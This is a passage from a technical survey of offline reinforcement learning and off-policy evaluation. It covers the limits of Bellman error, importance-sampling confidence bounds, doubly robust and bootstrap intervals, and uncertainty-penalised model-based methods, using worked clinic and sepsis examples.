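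Nobody knows how the coins fell in the second world, so in both worlds the log is a list of different states, each followed by a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. The logs therefore have the same distribution, and the observed score is 0.25 in both because every outcome is 0.5 away from the estimate. That score is entirely noise in the first world, where the squared Bellman error is 0, but entirely error in the second, where the squared Bellman error is 0.25. By the two-environment argument, any method for estimating the squared Bellman error must be off by at least 0.125 on average in at least one of the worlds.

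The value error can also differ between the two worlds. In the first, every policy has value 0.5, as predicted. In the second, a target policy might lead only to states with reward 0, so its value would be 0 rather than 0.5, even though C_π would be only 2.

A repeated state would help distinguish the worlds, because its outcomes would always agree in the second world but only half the time in the first. With N equally likely states, a log of n records contains a repeat with probability of about n²/(2N), as long as that number is small. For 10,000 patients and a trillion possible states, this is one in 20,000. Duan and colleagues prove more generally that, with one next state per record and no further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly minimal Bellman error unless the number of records grows as some power of the number of states.

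### Hidden states and a measurable substitute

In the coin example, a large enough log would contain repeated states. Sutton and Barto (2018) argue in *Reinforcement Learning* that if the learner sees only some features of each state, even an unlimited log may not be enough to measure an estimate's error. Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2026) summarize the proof in *Commit to the Bit*. The proof uses environments that produce the same distribution of features and rewards, but where the same estimate has different Bellman errors.

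In a variant of the coin example, suppose the clinic records nothing that distinguishes one patient from another. In one world, each recovery is an independent, fair coin toss. In the other, half of all patients always recover and the rest never do. The log is a random string of zeros and ones in both worlds, however long it gets, but an estimate of 0.5 has a squared Bellman error of 0 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Sutton and Barto also show that the estimate with the smallest Bellman error can differ between environments that produce indistinguishable logs. A learner therefore cannot reliably find that estimate from the log, even if it doesn't need to measure the error.

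Eberhard and colleagues respond by changing the quantity. Their *Bellman risk* conditions on the observed feature z instead of the hidden state:

Bellman risk = the average of ( v(z) − E[ r + v(z′) | z ] )²

Any two environments with the same distribution of observations provably have the same Bellman risk. For the indistinguishable patients, this risk is 0 in both environments because half of all patients recover in each. Bellman risk therefore does not reflect the difference between the environments that the learner cannot observe.

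The Bellman risk can even lead to better decisions. In one of their examples, an agent can leave by a nearby exit and collect 1, or walk down a corridor whose states all look the same. Suppose the corridor has ten states. Each step costs 1, including the step into the corridor, and the far end pays 10. Once inside, the agent can expect a total of 1. Entering costs 1, so the walk is worth 0 and the nearby exit is better. If the learner must give the whole corridor one value, minimizing the Bellman error gives 10, which makes the walk look worth 9. Minimizing the Bellman risk gives 1, the correct value at the entrance.

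This works because the agent always enters the corridor at the same place. Eberhard and colleagues' guarantees for decisions require this kind of regularity or a weaker version of it, and both are assumptions about the hidden environment. The Bellman risk also averages over hidden states in the proportions produced by the data-collecting policy, which a new policy may change. The Bellman risk does not solve the problem of states that appear only once, either. If the learner observes the full state, the Bellman risk is the Bellman error, and a log of 10,000 unique patients is as uninformative about it as before.

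### When the Bellman error is known exactly

Even an exact measurement of the Bellman error on the logged pairs might give little information about the value error. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* with two states and no rewards, so every true value is 0. The log contains one transition, from the first state to the second.

Suppose the learner estimates the first state's value at C and the second's at C/γ. The Bellman error on the log is C − γ(C/γ) = 0, but the value error in the first state is C, which can be any number. Now suppose the estimates are 0 and −C/γ. The value error in the first state is 0, but the Bellman error there is C. The two errors can differ this way because the log has no row starting from the second state, so the data cannot show whether that state's estimated value is correct. Noise plays no part, because the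 move always has the same result.

With complete coverage, a Bellman error of zero everywhere implies correct values, but the size of a nonzero Bellman error is a poor guide to the size of the value error. The Bellman error equals the value error at one step minus γ times the expected value error at the next. If γ is 0.99 and every estimate is too high by 1, the Bellman error is only 0.01. If each estimate is instead too high or too low by 1 at random, the average absolute Bellman error is 1, although the value errors are just as large. Fujimoto and colleagues show that, at this γ, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 under the target policy is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

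They found the same problem in standard benchmarks. They trained value estimates on a million steps recorded under the target policy, where coverage should be best. One method minimized the Bellman error directly. Another, fitted Q-evaluation, repeatedly fitted a new estimate to the reward plus the previous estimate at the next state. The direct method had a lower Bellman error but a higher value error. The gap grew when the data came from a different policy. In that case, the direct method had almost no Bellman error but still got the values badly wrong, even for state-action pairs in its training data. This is consistent with the bound above, which gives only an upper limit on the value error and requires good coverage.

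### How many records the worst cases need

A learner might do better if it knew that the true values belong to a class of functions it has chosen, such as all weighted sums of 20 known features. This assumption is called *realizability*. In ordinary prediction, if realizability holds and the data cover the features well, a moderate number of records is enough for accurate estimates. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that these conditions are not enough for decisions over many steps.

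In some environments with H steps, any algorithm needs on the order of (d/2)^H records to estimate a policy's value to within a constant. This holds even when the values of every policy, not only the target policy, are weighted sums of d known features and the log covers all d feature directions as evenly as possible.

With d = 20 and H = 10, each step has ten ordinary states and one special state. The first action always leads to the next special state, while the second leads from an ordinary state to another ordinary one. Wang and colleagues choose the features of the special state so that its value must be √10, or about 3.2, times the value of the first action in an ordinary state at the same step. Since that action leads to the next special state, where the same relation holds, the factors multiply to 100,000 over ten steps.

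The log contains only ordinary states, where the reward is 0 until the last step and then either 1 or −1. The average of these final rewards is either 0 or 0.00001. The target policy starts in a special state, so its value is either 0 or 1. To find out which, the learner has to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 50.0005% of the time, which takes on the order of ten billion tosses.

Perdomo, Bartlett and colleagues (2022), in *A Complete Characterization of Linear Estimators for Offline Policy Evaluation*, ask which individual problems are solvable when the target policy's values are weighted sums of known features. One classical method succeeds if a matrix built from the features at successive steps is invertible. If it is not, no method in a broad class of linear estimators succeeds, even with infinite data. The learner can estimate this matrix from the log, but the result assumes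 realizability, meaning that the values are in fact weighted sums of the features.

Wang and colleagues' log never visits the special states, so C_π is infinite even though the features are well covered. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*, remove this limitation by guaranteeing a coverage ratio of at most 16 for every policy at every step. They also give the learner a class of two functions, one of which gives the true values of every policy.

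In their construction, an agent chooses between a safe option worth 3/8 and a risky one. The risky option leads to one of a huge number of intermediate states, but only to those in a hidden group. States in the group lead to success, worth 1, or to failure, worth 0. States outside it, which no policy can reach, lead to failure or to a third outcome, Z. The log samples all the intermediate states evenly but never shows what Z is worth. Leaving out discounting, the two kinds of world are:

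| | First kind | Second kind |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states in the hidden group | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of success from inside the group | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from outside the group | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Worth of Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Value of the risky option | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In both kinds of world, the intermediate states in the log lead to success 1/8 of the time, to Z 3/8 of the time and to failure half the time. Each candidate value function therefore gets the same observed score in both kinds of world. On these rows, the function that is right for the first kind scores about 0.10 and the other scores 0.25. They fit all other rows equally well. A learner that picked the function with the lower score would choose the first one in either kind of world, and in the second kind it would wrongly take the safe option.

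To do better, the learner needs several records that involve the same intermediate state, and these are rare when there are many states. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of records must grow at least as the cube root of the number of states. For a trillion states, their proof covers only logs of up to about 500 records. But the requirement grows without limit as the number of states increases, even if the coverage ratio and the number of candidate functions stay the same.

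In a second construction, the log contains no unreachable states because it comes from policies that somebody could actually run. The required number of records still grows either as a power of the number of states or exponentially in the coverage ratio or the effective number of steps. Both proofs assume that the log consists of separate rows rather than whole histories. In the first construction, whole histories that began with the risky option would reveal its success rate directly, and Foster and colleagues asked whether such data could avoid the difficulty more generally.

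### Bellman completeness

The usual way out is a stronger assumption about the class of functions. For any f, let Tf be the function that gives the expected reward plus the discounted estimate at the next step:

(Tf)(s,a) = E[ r + γ f(s′,π) | s,a ]

The Bellman error is then f − Tf. A class is *Bellman complete* if Tf belongs to it whenever f does.

Completeness lets the learner measure the noise. The noise in the observed score of f is the lowest average squared error that any function g could achieve in predicting r + γf(s′,π) from s and a, and the best such g is Tf. If Tf is in the class, the learner can estimate ℰ(f) by searching the class for the best g and subtracting its score from that of f. Jiang and Xie show that the error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to the logarithm of the number of functions in the class, divided by the number of records. If the learner is also given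 a limit on C_π, it can bound the value error.

In the coin example, the same log gives different estimates depending only on the choice of class. Suppose the class contains only constants. The best constant is about 0.5, with a score of 0.25, so the learner subtracts 0.25 from 0.25 and estimates a Bellman error of 0. This is right if each payoff is a fresh toss. It is wrong if a single toss fixed each state's payoff permanently, because Tf then varies from state to state and is not in the class. Suppose instead that the class contains every possible function. One of them matches every payoff in the log, so the learner subtracts 0 and estimates 0.25, which is right only if the payoffs are fixed. The class of all functions is complete in any environment, but it is so large that the guarantee is useless for a log of unique states.

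T contains the true probabilities of rewards and next states, so saying that a small class is complete is a claim about the true environment. There is sometimes reason to believe this claim. Jiang and Xie describe environments whose transition probabilities have a simple linear structure in known features. In these environments, the weighted sums of those features form a complete class. A learner that knows a limited family of environments containing the true one can also construct a complete class from that family.

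Realizability alone does not make the standard methods reliable. Fitted Q-evaluation can diverge even with infinite data and a one-parameter function class that contains the true values. This can happen because each round fits the Bellman backup Tf of the latest estimate f, and Tf may lie outside the class.

Enlarging a class of functions can make it incomplete, because each added function f brings a new requirement that Tf be in the class too. In ordinary prediction, by contrast, a learner whose class may be too small can use a larger one if it has more data. In Foster and colleagues' second kind of world, the class that contains only the true value function is complete, but adding the other candidate makes it incomplete. For that candidate, Tf is 1/2 in the hidden group and 1/6 outside it, and neither function in the class has those values. To be sure of completeness without knowing the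 hidden group, the learner would have to add a function for every group of states that might be the hidden one, and the number of such groups grows exponentially with the number of states.

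## Confidence intervals that need the logging policy instead of the environment

Bellman completeness and a limit on C_π are both claims about the true environment. A learner doesn't need them if it knows the probability with which the logging policy chose each action. If the logging policy sometimes takes every action that the target policy would take, the learner can use these probabilities to compute a valid confidence interval on the target policy's value without a model of the environment. This is the strongest objection to the idea that nobody can certify an error without knowing the environment.

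### How the unknown probabilities cancel

Let τ be one patient's whole history, from the first state to the last reward, and let R(τ) be its total discounted reward. The probability of a history under the target policy is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses:

Pr_π(τ) = Pr(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × P(r₀,s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(r₁,s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

The formula for the logging policy is the same, except that π_D replaces π. Dividing one by the other removes the probability of the first state and every factor that contains P:

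w(τ) = Pr_π(τ) / Pr_D(τ) = [π(a₀|s₀) / π_D(a₀|s₀)] × [π(a₁|s₁) / π_D(a₁|s₁)] × …

The learner knows everything on the right-hand side. *Importance sampling* multiplies the return of each logged history by this weight and averages the results. The average has the correct mean, because

E_D[ w(τ) R(τ) ] = Σ Pr_D(τ) × (Pr_π(τ) / Pr_D(τ)) × R(τ) = Σ Pr_π(τ) R(τ) = J(π)

Severe patients could get drug B at up to two visits, and the true value for them was 0.75. Suppose a computer had tossed a fair coin at each visit to choose between the drugs. A quarter of the patients get drug B and recover after the first visit. The target policy is twice as likely as the coin to prescribe this way, so these patients have a weight of 2. One patient in sixteen gets drug B twice and recovers after the second visit, with a weight of 4. Everyone else adds nothing to the average, because they either received drug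 A at some point, which makes their weight 0, or never recovered. The weighted average is 0.25 × 2 + 0.0625 × 4 = 0.75. To compute it from a log, the clinic only has to count recoveries and look up the coin's probabilities.

The estimate is an average of independent quantities, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a certified bound on its error. Jiang and Xie describe this as an exact counterpart of held-out testing. Suppose the coin had chosen the first prescription for all 20,000 of the clinic's patients, and only that prescription counts. The weighted returns for drug B are then 0 or 2, and the 95% margin is 1.9 percentage points. The true value of giving everyone drug B was 0.78, so a typical interval would run from about 0.76 to 0.80. The learned model had predicted 0.87, so the clinic could certify, without knowing P, that the model overestimated this policy's value by between 7 and 11 points.

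The method also avoids the difficulties of large state spaces, because it uses states only to look up the probabilities of actions. This is why applying it to whole histories would work in Foster and colleagues' first construction, however many intermediate states there were. Jiang and Xie note that companies already use importance sampling for problems with a single decision. These companies often add a little random exploration to their systems to make the logs useful for it.

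### A lower bound that survives extreme weights

With several decisions, the product of ratios can become very large, and Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the largest possible value. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) avoids this problem for lower bounds, which matter most to someone worried that a new policy will do badly.

The method first rescales returns to lie between 0 and 1, so that no weighted return X = wR can be negative. It then replaces every weighted return above some threshold c with c, which gives Y = min(X, c). Y lies between 0 and c, however large X can get. Since Y is never larger than X, its mean is never larger than J(π), so any valid lower bound on the mean of Y is also a valid lower bound on J(π).

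To bound the mean of Y, Thomas and colleagues extend an inequality by Maurer and Pontil, called the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the variance observed in the sample. With a single threshold, it states that with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) ≥ Ȳ − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where Ȳ is the average of the clipped returns and V is their sample variance. The threshold appears directly only in the last term, which shrinks as 1/n. A low threshold discards much of the return, while a high one makes the last two terms large. The threshold must not depend on the records that go into the bound, so Thomas and colleagues choose it using a twentieth of the log and compute the bound from the rest.

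They tested the bound on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They had 100,000 runs of 20 steps. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible one was over a billion. The best threshold was around 100. The methods gave these 95% lower bounds on a value that could only lie between 0 and 1:

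| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein without clipping | −129,703 |
| Anderson's inequality, which uses the whole distribution of the sample | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein with clipping | 0.154 |

Their other test used a simulator that Adobe had fitted to data from a large company's website. A policy chose between two classes of advertisement up to 20 times per visitor, and the reward was the number of clicks. The logging policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new policy 0.086. With 2 million logged visitors, the lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just enough to certify an improvement. With 5 million, it was 0.0803. Two million records is a lot for comparing two policies over 20 steps, but the website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day.

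This lower bound stays valid even if the target policy takes actions that the logging policy never takes. Histories with those actions are missing from the log, so they contribute nothing to the average, and since returns cannot be negative, leaving them out can only lower the estimate. Applying the same argument to failures, 1 − R, gives an upper bound on the value. For the director who considered giving a tenth of future patients the untried drug B, each logged patient has a weight of 0.9, and the two bounds give the same interval as before, 50% to 68%. For a policy of always giving drug B, every weight is 0 and the interval is 0 to 100%, as it must be by the two-world argument.

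### The price of a long horizon

Suppose the logging policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each step, and the target policy always takes one particular action in each state. The learner gets information from a logged history only if all its actions match the target policy's. Over H steps, the probability of a match is 1/2^H. Among 1,000 histories, the learner should expect about one match when there are 10 steps and about 0.001 when there are 20.

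The variance of the estimate shows the same thing:

Var = ( E_D[ w² R² ] − J(π)² ) / n

A matching history has weight 2^H. If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expectation in this formula is 2^H × J(π). With 1,000 histories and a policy whose value is 0.5, the standard error is 0.7 at 10 steps and 23 at 20 steps, even though the value cannot exceed 1. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 200,000 histories at 10 steps and 200 million at 20.

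At 20 steps, about 999 logs in 1,000 contain no match, so their estimate is 0. In the remaining log, a single success has a weight of about a million and produces an estimate of roughly 1,000. The estimator is unbiased only in the sense that these estimates average out to the correct value. In a log with no match, the estimated variance is also 0, so a reader who relied on it would think the estimate was perfect.

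Jiang and Xie give the general rule that if no action is more than C times as likely under the target policy as under the logging policy, the error bound grows with √(C^H/n), where H is the number of steps and n is the number of logged trajectories. C^H stays small when the two policies are close. Over 20 steps, it is about 2.7 for C = 1.05 and about a million for C = 2.

Importance sampling can need more data than methods that make assumptions about the environment. Jiang and Xie describe a problem with two actions and a single state that never changes. A thousand logged histories of 20 steps would contain about 10,000 trials of each action, which is plenty for estimating its average reward and hence the value of any policy. This works only because the state captures everything that matters about the past, which is an assumption about the environment. Importance sampling doesn't make that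 assumption, so it still needs whole matching sequences.

Without such an assumption, no method can avoid wide intervals in the worst case. Suppose a patient can recover only after one exact sequence of 20 binary choices. In one world that sequence always works, and in another it never does. A log of 1,000 random sequences includes the right one with probability 0.001, and otherwise it looks the same in both worlds. A 95% interval for the probability of recovery under the policy that follows this sequence must therefore contain both 0 and 1 on at least 89% of logs, even though the learner has the exact logging probabilities and the logging policy could have produced every sequence.

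### Effective sample sizes in hospital records

Statisticians summarize the damage from uneven weights with the *effective sample size*:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If all the weights are equal, n_eff is the number of records. If k of them are equal and the rest are 0, n_eff is k. If one weight is much larger than all the others combined, n_eff is close to 1.

Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 sepsis patients in each test set, and their learned policy recommended one combination of doses for each state. On average, only 25 patients had received exactly the recommended treatment throughout. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167. The patients who matched the learned policy also had shorter stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients, because a longer stay gives the doctors' treatment more chances to differ from the policy's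 recommendation.

The estimates were correspondingly poor. Plain importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records is a common remedy. It keeps estimates within the range of observed returns but introduces bias. With this method, never giving fluids or blood-pressure drugs appeared to be the best policy. Patients who received neither were mostly less ill to begin with. Accurate weights would correct for this by counting severely ill untreated patients more heavily, but they can't if the log has hardly any.

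Bias of this kind can affect the confidence interval as well as the estimate. The AI Clinician, a program that recommends sepsis treatment, was evaluated with an estimator that converges to the right value as the log grows. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), by the program's developers, acknowledges that the estimator and the interval around it may still be biased for a finite log.

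Larger databases don't necessarily help. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated a learned policy for preventing blood clots after a stroke on the records of 44,894 patients. The effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21% of the patients, below the 10% that the paper cites as a common minimum for reliable estimates. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating policies that stay close to what doctors do and that sometimes choose among several actions, because both properties raise the effective sample size. The advice is sensible, but it means the policies a learner can certify from a log are mostly modest revisions of the one that produced it.

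### Using a model without trusting it

A learned model can reduce the variance without becoming an assumption. For a single decision, let q̂(s,a) be the model's prediction of the reward. The *doubly robust* estimate averages the following quantity over the log:

Σ_a π(a|s) q̂(s,a) + w × ( r − q̂(s,a) )

The sum is the model's prediction for the target policy. The other term corrects it using the model's weighted error on the logged action. If the weights are right and the model was fitted on different records, the average is unbiased however inaccurate the model is.

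Suppose a computer gives severe patients drug B with a known probability of 0.1. The model predicts that 0.8 of them will recover on it, but the true rate is 0.5. Patients on drug B make up a tenth of the log, and each has a weight of 10 and an average error of −0.3, so the average correction is 0.1 × 10 × (−0.3) = −0.3, which brings the estimate to 0.5. Even this inaccurate model lowers the variance per record from 4.75 with plain importance sampling to 3.31. A perfect model would lower it only to 2.5, because nobody can predict an individual recovery and the weights still magnify that randomness.

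Exact certificates exist for this one-step case. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) uses doubly robust intervals that are valid at every sample size at once, so an analyst can check them after each new record and stop at any time. The logging policy may change in response to earlier results. The guarantee requires rewards between 0 and 1 and known logging probabilities, but not a correct model.

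When there are several decisions, the correction uses the cumulative weight at each step. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, reported that their version often had a mean squared error orders of magnitude lower than earlier methods. In general, though, the exponential growth remains. Jiang and Xie point out that doubly robust estimators need roughly as much data as plain importance sampling.

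When few records match, the estimate depends mostly on the model. If no record has a positive weight, the correction is 0 and the estimate is just the model's prediction. Gottesman and colleagues saw this effect in their sepsis data. A doubly robust estimate suggested that the learned policy was better than the doctors', but the model had overestimated the learned policy's value and this error carried over into the estimate. The apparent advantage disappeared when they used an estimator without a model.

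Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, limit the problem by restricting the policy to treatments proposed by a language model that has learned to imitate clinicians. A separate value estimate picks one of the proposed treatments. The researchers can calculate the exact probability that the policy takes each of the 25 possible actions, which gives them the numerator of every weight. Using a doubly robust method, they estimate that the policy's value is 0.214 higher than the clinicians', with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. However, they had to estimate the clinicians' action probabilities and clip some of the weights. Clipping a doubly robust correction can move the estimate in either direction, so Thomas and colleagues' argument for one-sided safety does not apply.

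### Bootstrap intervals

Exact bounds are wide because they allow for the worst distribution compatible with their assumptions. The *bootstrap* instead estimates the uncertainty from the log. It draws n histories from the log at random, allowing repeats, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this perhaps 2,000 times. The value that 5% of these estimates fall below serves as a 95% lower bound. The method assumes that the resampled logs differ from one another in much the same way as real logs would, which is increasingly true as n grows but may be false for any particular n.

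Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, call such bounds "semi-safe". They applied the bootstrap to both the prediction of a fitted model and a weighted doubly robust estimate. In a mountain-car problem and a simulated course with cliffs, both methods generally gave tighter bounds from less data than importance sampling alone. They repeated each experiment 100 or 400 times and found error rates close to the permitted 5%, and well below it for mountain car, except with extremely small logs.

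The purely model-based version has no guarantee if the model is the wrong type. The bootstrap measures how much an estimate varies from log to log, so it misses a bias that affects every log equally. Suppose the clinic fits a model that ignores severity. Nearly all its 7,000 or so patients on drug B had mild infections, so the model predicts that about 90% of all patients would recover on drug B. The bootstrap interval would run from 89% to 91%, but the true value is 78%. More patients would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. In Hanna and colleagues' cliff problem, a model with unsuitable features made the lower bound settle well below the true value. That bound was still valid, though looser than necessary, but they warn that the bias could equally have been upwards. The doubly robust version does not have this lasting bias, because with enough data its weights correct the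 model's errors.

Hanna and colleagues also derived a bound on the model's bias. It depends on the unknown P through the Kullback–Leibler divergence between P and P̂, a measure of how much the two distributions differ. In problems with discrete states, the learner can instead use the model's average log loss on weighted records, which is computable and never smaller than the divergence. But the log loss also includes the environment's own randomness, much as the observed score did for the Bellman error. Even if the model is exactly right and the only uncertain event is one fair coin toss, the resulting bound on the bias is more than twice the largest possible total reward. Hanna and colleagues found their bound too loose to subtract from an estimate.

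Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, use the fitted model to generate entirely new logs under the logging policy, instead of resampling old histories. This lets them use fragments of histories as well as complete ones. They prove that the coverage of their intervals, meaning how often the intervals contain the true value, approaches the stated level as the log grows. The proof requires a finite number of states and a logging policy that reaches every state-action pair the target policy would reach. They measured the coverage of nominal 95% intervals in a grid world with a cliff, where each fall costs 50 points and every other move costs 1:

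| Logged episodes | Coverage, new logs from the model | Average width | Coverage, resampled episodes | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 687 | 93% | 944 |
| 100 | 86% | 96 | 99% | 67 |
| 200 | 88% | 5.6 | 94% | 5.6 |
| 500 | 95% | 3.5 | 93% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 94% | 2.5 | 94% | 2.5 |

These percentages come from 100 repetitions, so differences of a few points mean little, but 72% is clearly below 95%. A likely reason is that a model fitted by counting gives zero probability to any move absent from the log, so none of its artificial logs can contain that move. In Wang and colleagues' other test problem, coverage was already 89% with 50 episodes, so the number of episodes needed for accurate coverage depends on the environment. They could measure coverage only because they had built the environments themselves.

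### Intervals that use synthetic data

However many artificial histories a generative model produces, they contain no new facts about the environment. Simply adding them to the real histories to fill gaps in the log can therefore make confidence intervals too narrow. In all four test domains in *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025), importance sampling on the combined data gave intervals that missed the true value. In a sepsis simulator, one such interval was 0.008 wide, whereas valid intervals were wider than 1.

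One of their two methods, DR-PPI, corrects for this. It fits a generative model to half the real histories and simulates the target policy many times to estimate its value. In the other half, it subtracts the synthetic returns from the weighted real returns with the same starting states, and adds the average difference to the estimate. Then it swaps the halves and averages the results. Any bias in the synthetic returns is added in the simulation and subtracted in the correction, so it cancels on average. The coverage is therefore asymptotically correct even if the model is wrong, provided that the weights are correct and bounded. In practice, Mandyam and colleagues sometimes clip the weights, which their proofs do not cover.

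The other method, CP-Gen, gives an interval for patients who start in a particular state. It collects the differences between real and synthetic returns, reweights them for the target policy, and uses the range that contains most of them as a margin around the simulated value. Its coverage can fall short of the stated level. The shortfall depends on the size of the log and on how smoothly the policies and the environment vary between similar states, so bounding it requires an assumption about P.

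Measured coverage at a nominal 95% was 96% to 98% for DR-PPI and 92% to 98% for CP-Gen, over 25 or 50 repetitions in each domain. DR-PPI's intervals were sometimes wide, though. In an inventory problem where the true value was −429, its interval was 1,918 wide, compared with 1,930 for importance sampling without synthetic data. In the sepsis simulator, the width fell by about 20%, from 1.48 to 1.19.

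### What known probabilities can replace

Importance sampling lets a learner certify a value error without knowing the true environment when the sequences of decisions are short. It uses the logging probabilities instead, which are much easier to obtain than P. For example, a clinic can decide to prescribe drug B to one patient in ten and record that it did so, even though it doesn't know how patients will respond before trying it.

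However, the certificate covers only the value of one policy, not the model behind the prediction. In the two-visit example, an overstated recovery rate and an understated number of second visits partly cancelled at the first visit. If such errors cancelled completely under one policy, the model would predict that policy's value correctly but could still be badly wrong about another policy. To certify the other policy's value, the learner would have to compute new weights, and the log might contain far fewer matches.

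The impossibility result for untried actions also holds, and a learner still needs assumptions about the environment when sequences are long and the policies differ substantially. In most existing records, doctors did not choose treatments with recorded probabilities, so a learner has to estimate π_D. That estimate can be wrong, especially if the doctors acted on something they did not write down.

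Such mistakes go directly into the weights. If doctors gave severe patients drug B 10% of the time and the learner estimates 5%, the weights double and a recovery rate of 50% looks like 100%. The mistakes multiply over several decisions, so underestimating the doctors' probabilities by a tenth at each of 13 decisions makes a weight almost four times too large. Mandyam and colleagues tested the effect of mistakes in their inventory problem, where the logging policy chose each of 11 actions with probability 0.091. When they shifted ten of those probabilities by 0.02, DR-PPI's coverage fell from 96% to 82%.

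## Uncertainty penalties and Bayesian estimates of the model's own error

Importance sampling helps little when nobody recorded the logging probabilities, or when treatment runs over many steps. Many researchers therefore return to the learned model and accept a weaker guarantee than a certificate. The learner estimates how wrong its model might be at each state-action pair and avoids policies that rely on pairs where this estimate is large. It does not need the exact error if a policy's estimated value is still high after subtracting a large penalty for uncertainty.

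### Subtracting the doubt from the reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, gave this idea an influential form. They assume that the learner knows the rewards and has an error estimator u(s,a) that is never smaller than the model error:

TV( P̂(·|s,a), P(·|s,a) ) ≤ u(s,a) for every s and a

The learner then looks for the best policy in its own model, using the reward r − λu instead of r, where λ = γV_max.

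The proof uses the version of the value-error formula that weights each error by how often π visits the pair inside the model. As in the earlier bound, the error at each pair is at most γV_max × TV, and therefore at most λu. Subtracting this maximum at every pair gives

J(π) ≥ (1/(1 − γ)) × the average of [ r(s,a) − λu(s,a) ] over the model's occupancy

The learner can compute the right-hand side by simulation. Call it J̃(π), and let e(π) be the total deduction for policy π. If π̂ is the policy with the highest J̃, then for any other policy π

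J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) = J_P̂(π) − e(π) ≥ J(π) − 2e(π)

So the chosen policy can be worse than any other policy by at most twice that other policy's deduction. The deduction for the doctors' own policy should be small, because the model has plenty of data on what doctors do.

In the clinic's one-visit example, the model's only error is for severe cases on drug B, where it estimates a recovery rate of 0.8 and the true rate is 0.5. With λ = 1, u for that pair must therefore be at least 0.3. If u = 0.35, the penalised value of giving everyone drug B is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.765. This is below both the true value of 0.78 and the doctors' 0.81, so the clinic would rightly keep its present policy. If u = 0.1, the penalised value is 0.84, and the clinic would switch and do worse.

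Checking that u is large enough requires comparing it with TV(P̂, P), which depends on the true environment P. Setting u = 1 everywhere is always valid, because no total variation distance exceeds 1, but it is useless. In a small problem, the learner can do better by using a Hoeffding margin where it has data and 1 where it has none. For the five severe patients on drug B in the fitting data, the margin is 0.61, which is enough to rule out the switch. But if each state is a long list of measurements, almost every pair is new, and u stays at 1 nearly everywhere unless somebody assumes that similar patients respond similarly.

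### What stands in for the error estimator

In place of such a u, Yu and colleagues' working program trains several neural networks on the log and uses the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts as the penalty. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state and reward. Yu and colleagues write that this estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees" but is accurate enough to perform well in practice. They treat λ as a setting to tune. They note that it should be larger if the penalty underestimates the true error and smaller if it overestimates it, but the log alone doesn't show which is the case.

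Predicted variance also differs from model error. If a treatment works half the time and the model predicts exactly that, the variance is as large as it can be but the model error is zero. A model that assigns probability 1 to a recovery that never happens has the largest possible error, even though its predicted variance is zero.

Since their tests ran in simulators, Yu and colleagues could sometimes use the true model error as the penalty. In one test the log showed a simulated robot learning to run, and the learner had to make it jump. The average returns were:

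| Penalty | Average return |
|---|---|
| None | −981 |
| Disagreement between the networks | 3,577 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 4,017 |
| True model error | 3,819 |

A penalty clearly helped in this task, but the heuristic penalty did at least as well as one based on the true error, which is odd if the penalty works by measuring the error. On two of the four tasks, the researchers could not recover the true error from the simulator and the recorded data.

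### Unknown states and lowered values

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, replace the gradual penalty with a sharp boundary. A state-action pair is "known" if somebody can guarantee that the model error there is at most α, and "unknown" otherwise. In the learner's modified model, any unknown pair leads to a state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which pays the lowest possible reward at every step. Apart from an allowance for errors in the distribution of first states, the value of a policy in this model exceeds its true value by at most

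2γ R_max α / (1 − γ)²

where rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. For γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and α = 0.001, that is about 20, on a scale from −100 to 100.

Kidambi and colleagues also show that a cautious learner's policy may fall short of the best one even with unlimited data on the known pairs. The possible shortfall depends on how soon the best policy would reach an unknown pair. They construct environments in which no method that uses only the log can do much better.

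The guarantee holds only if the model's error is guaranteed to be small on every known pair, as the definition requires. In the experiments, however, a pair counts as known if the predictions of four networks differ by less than a tuned threshold. On four simulated robots, the value in the modified model tracked the true value closely during training and never exceeded it by much. Kidambi and colleagues could compare the two values because they had the simulators.

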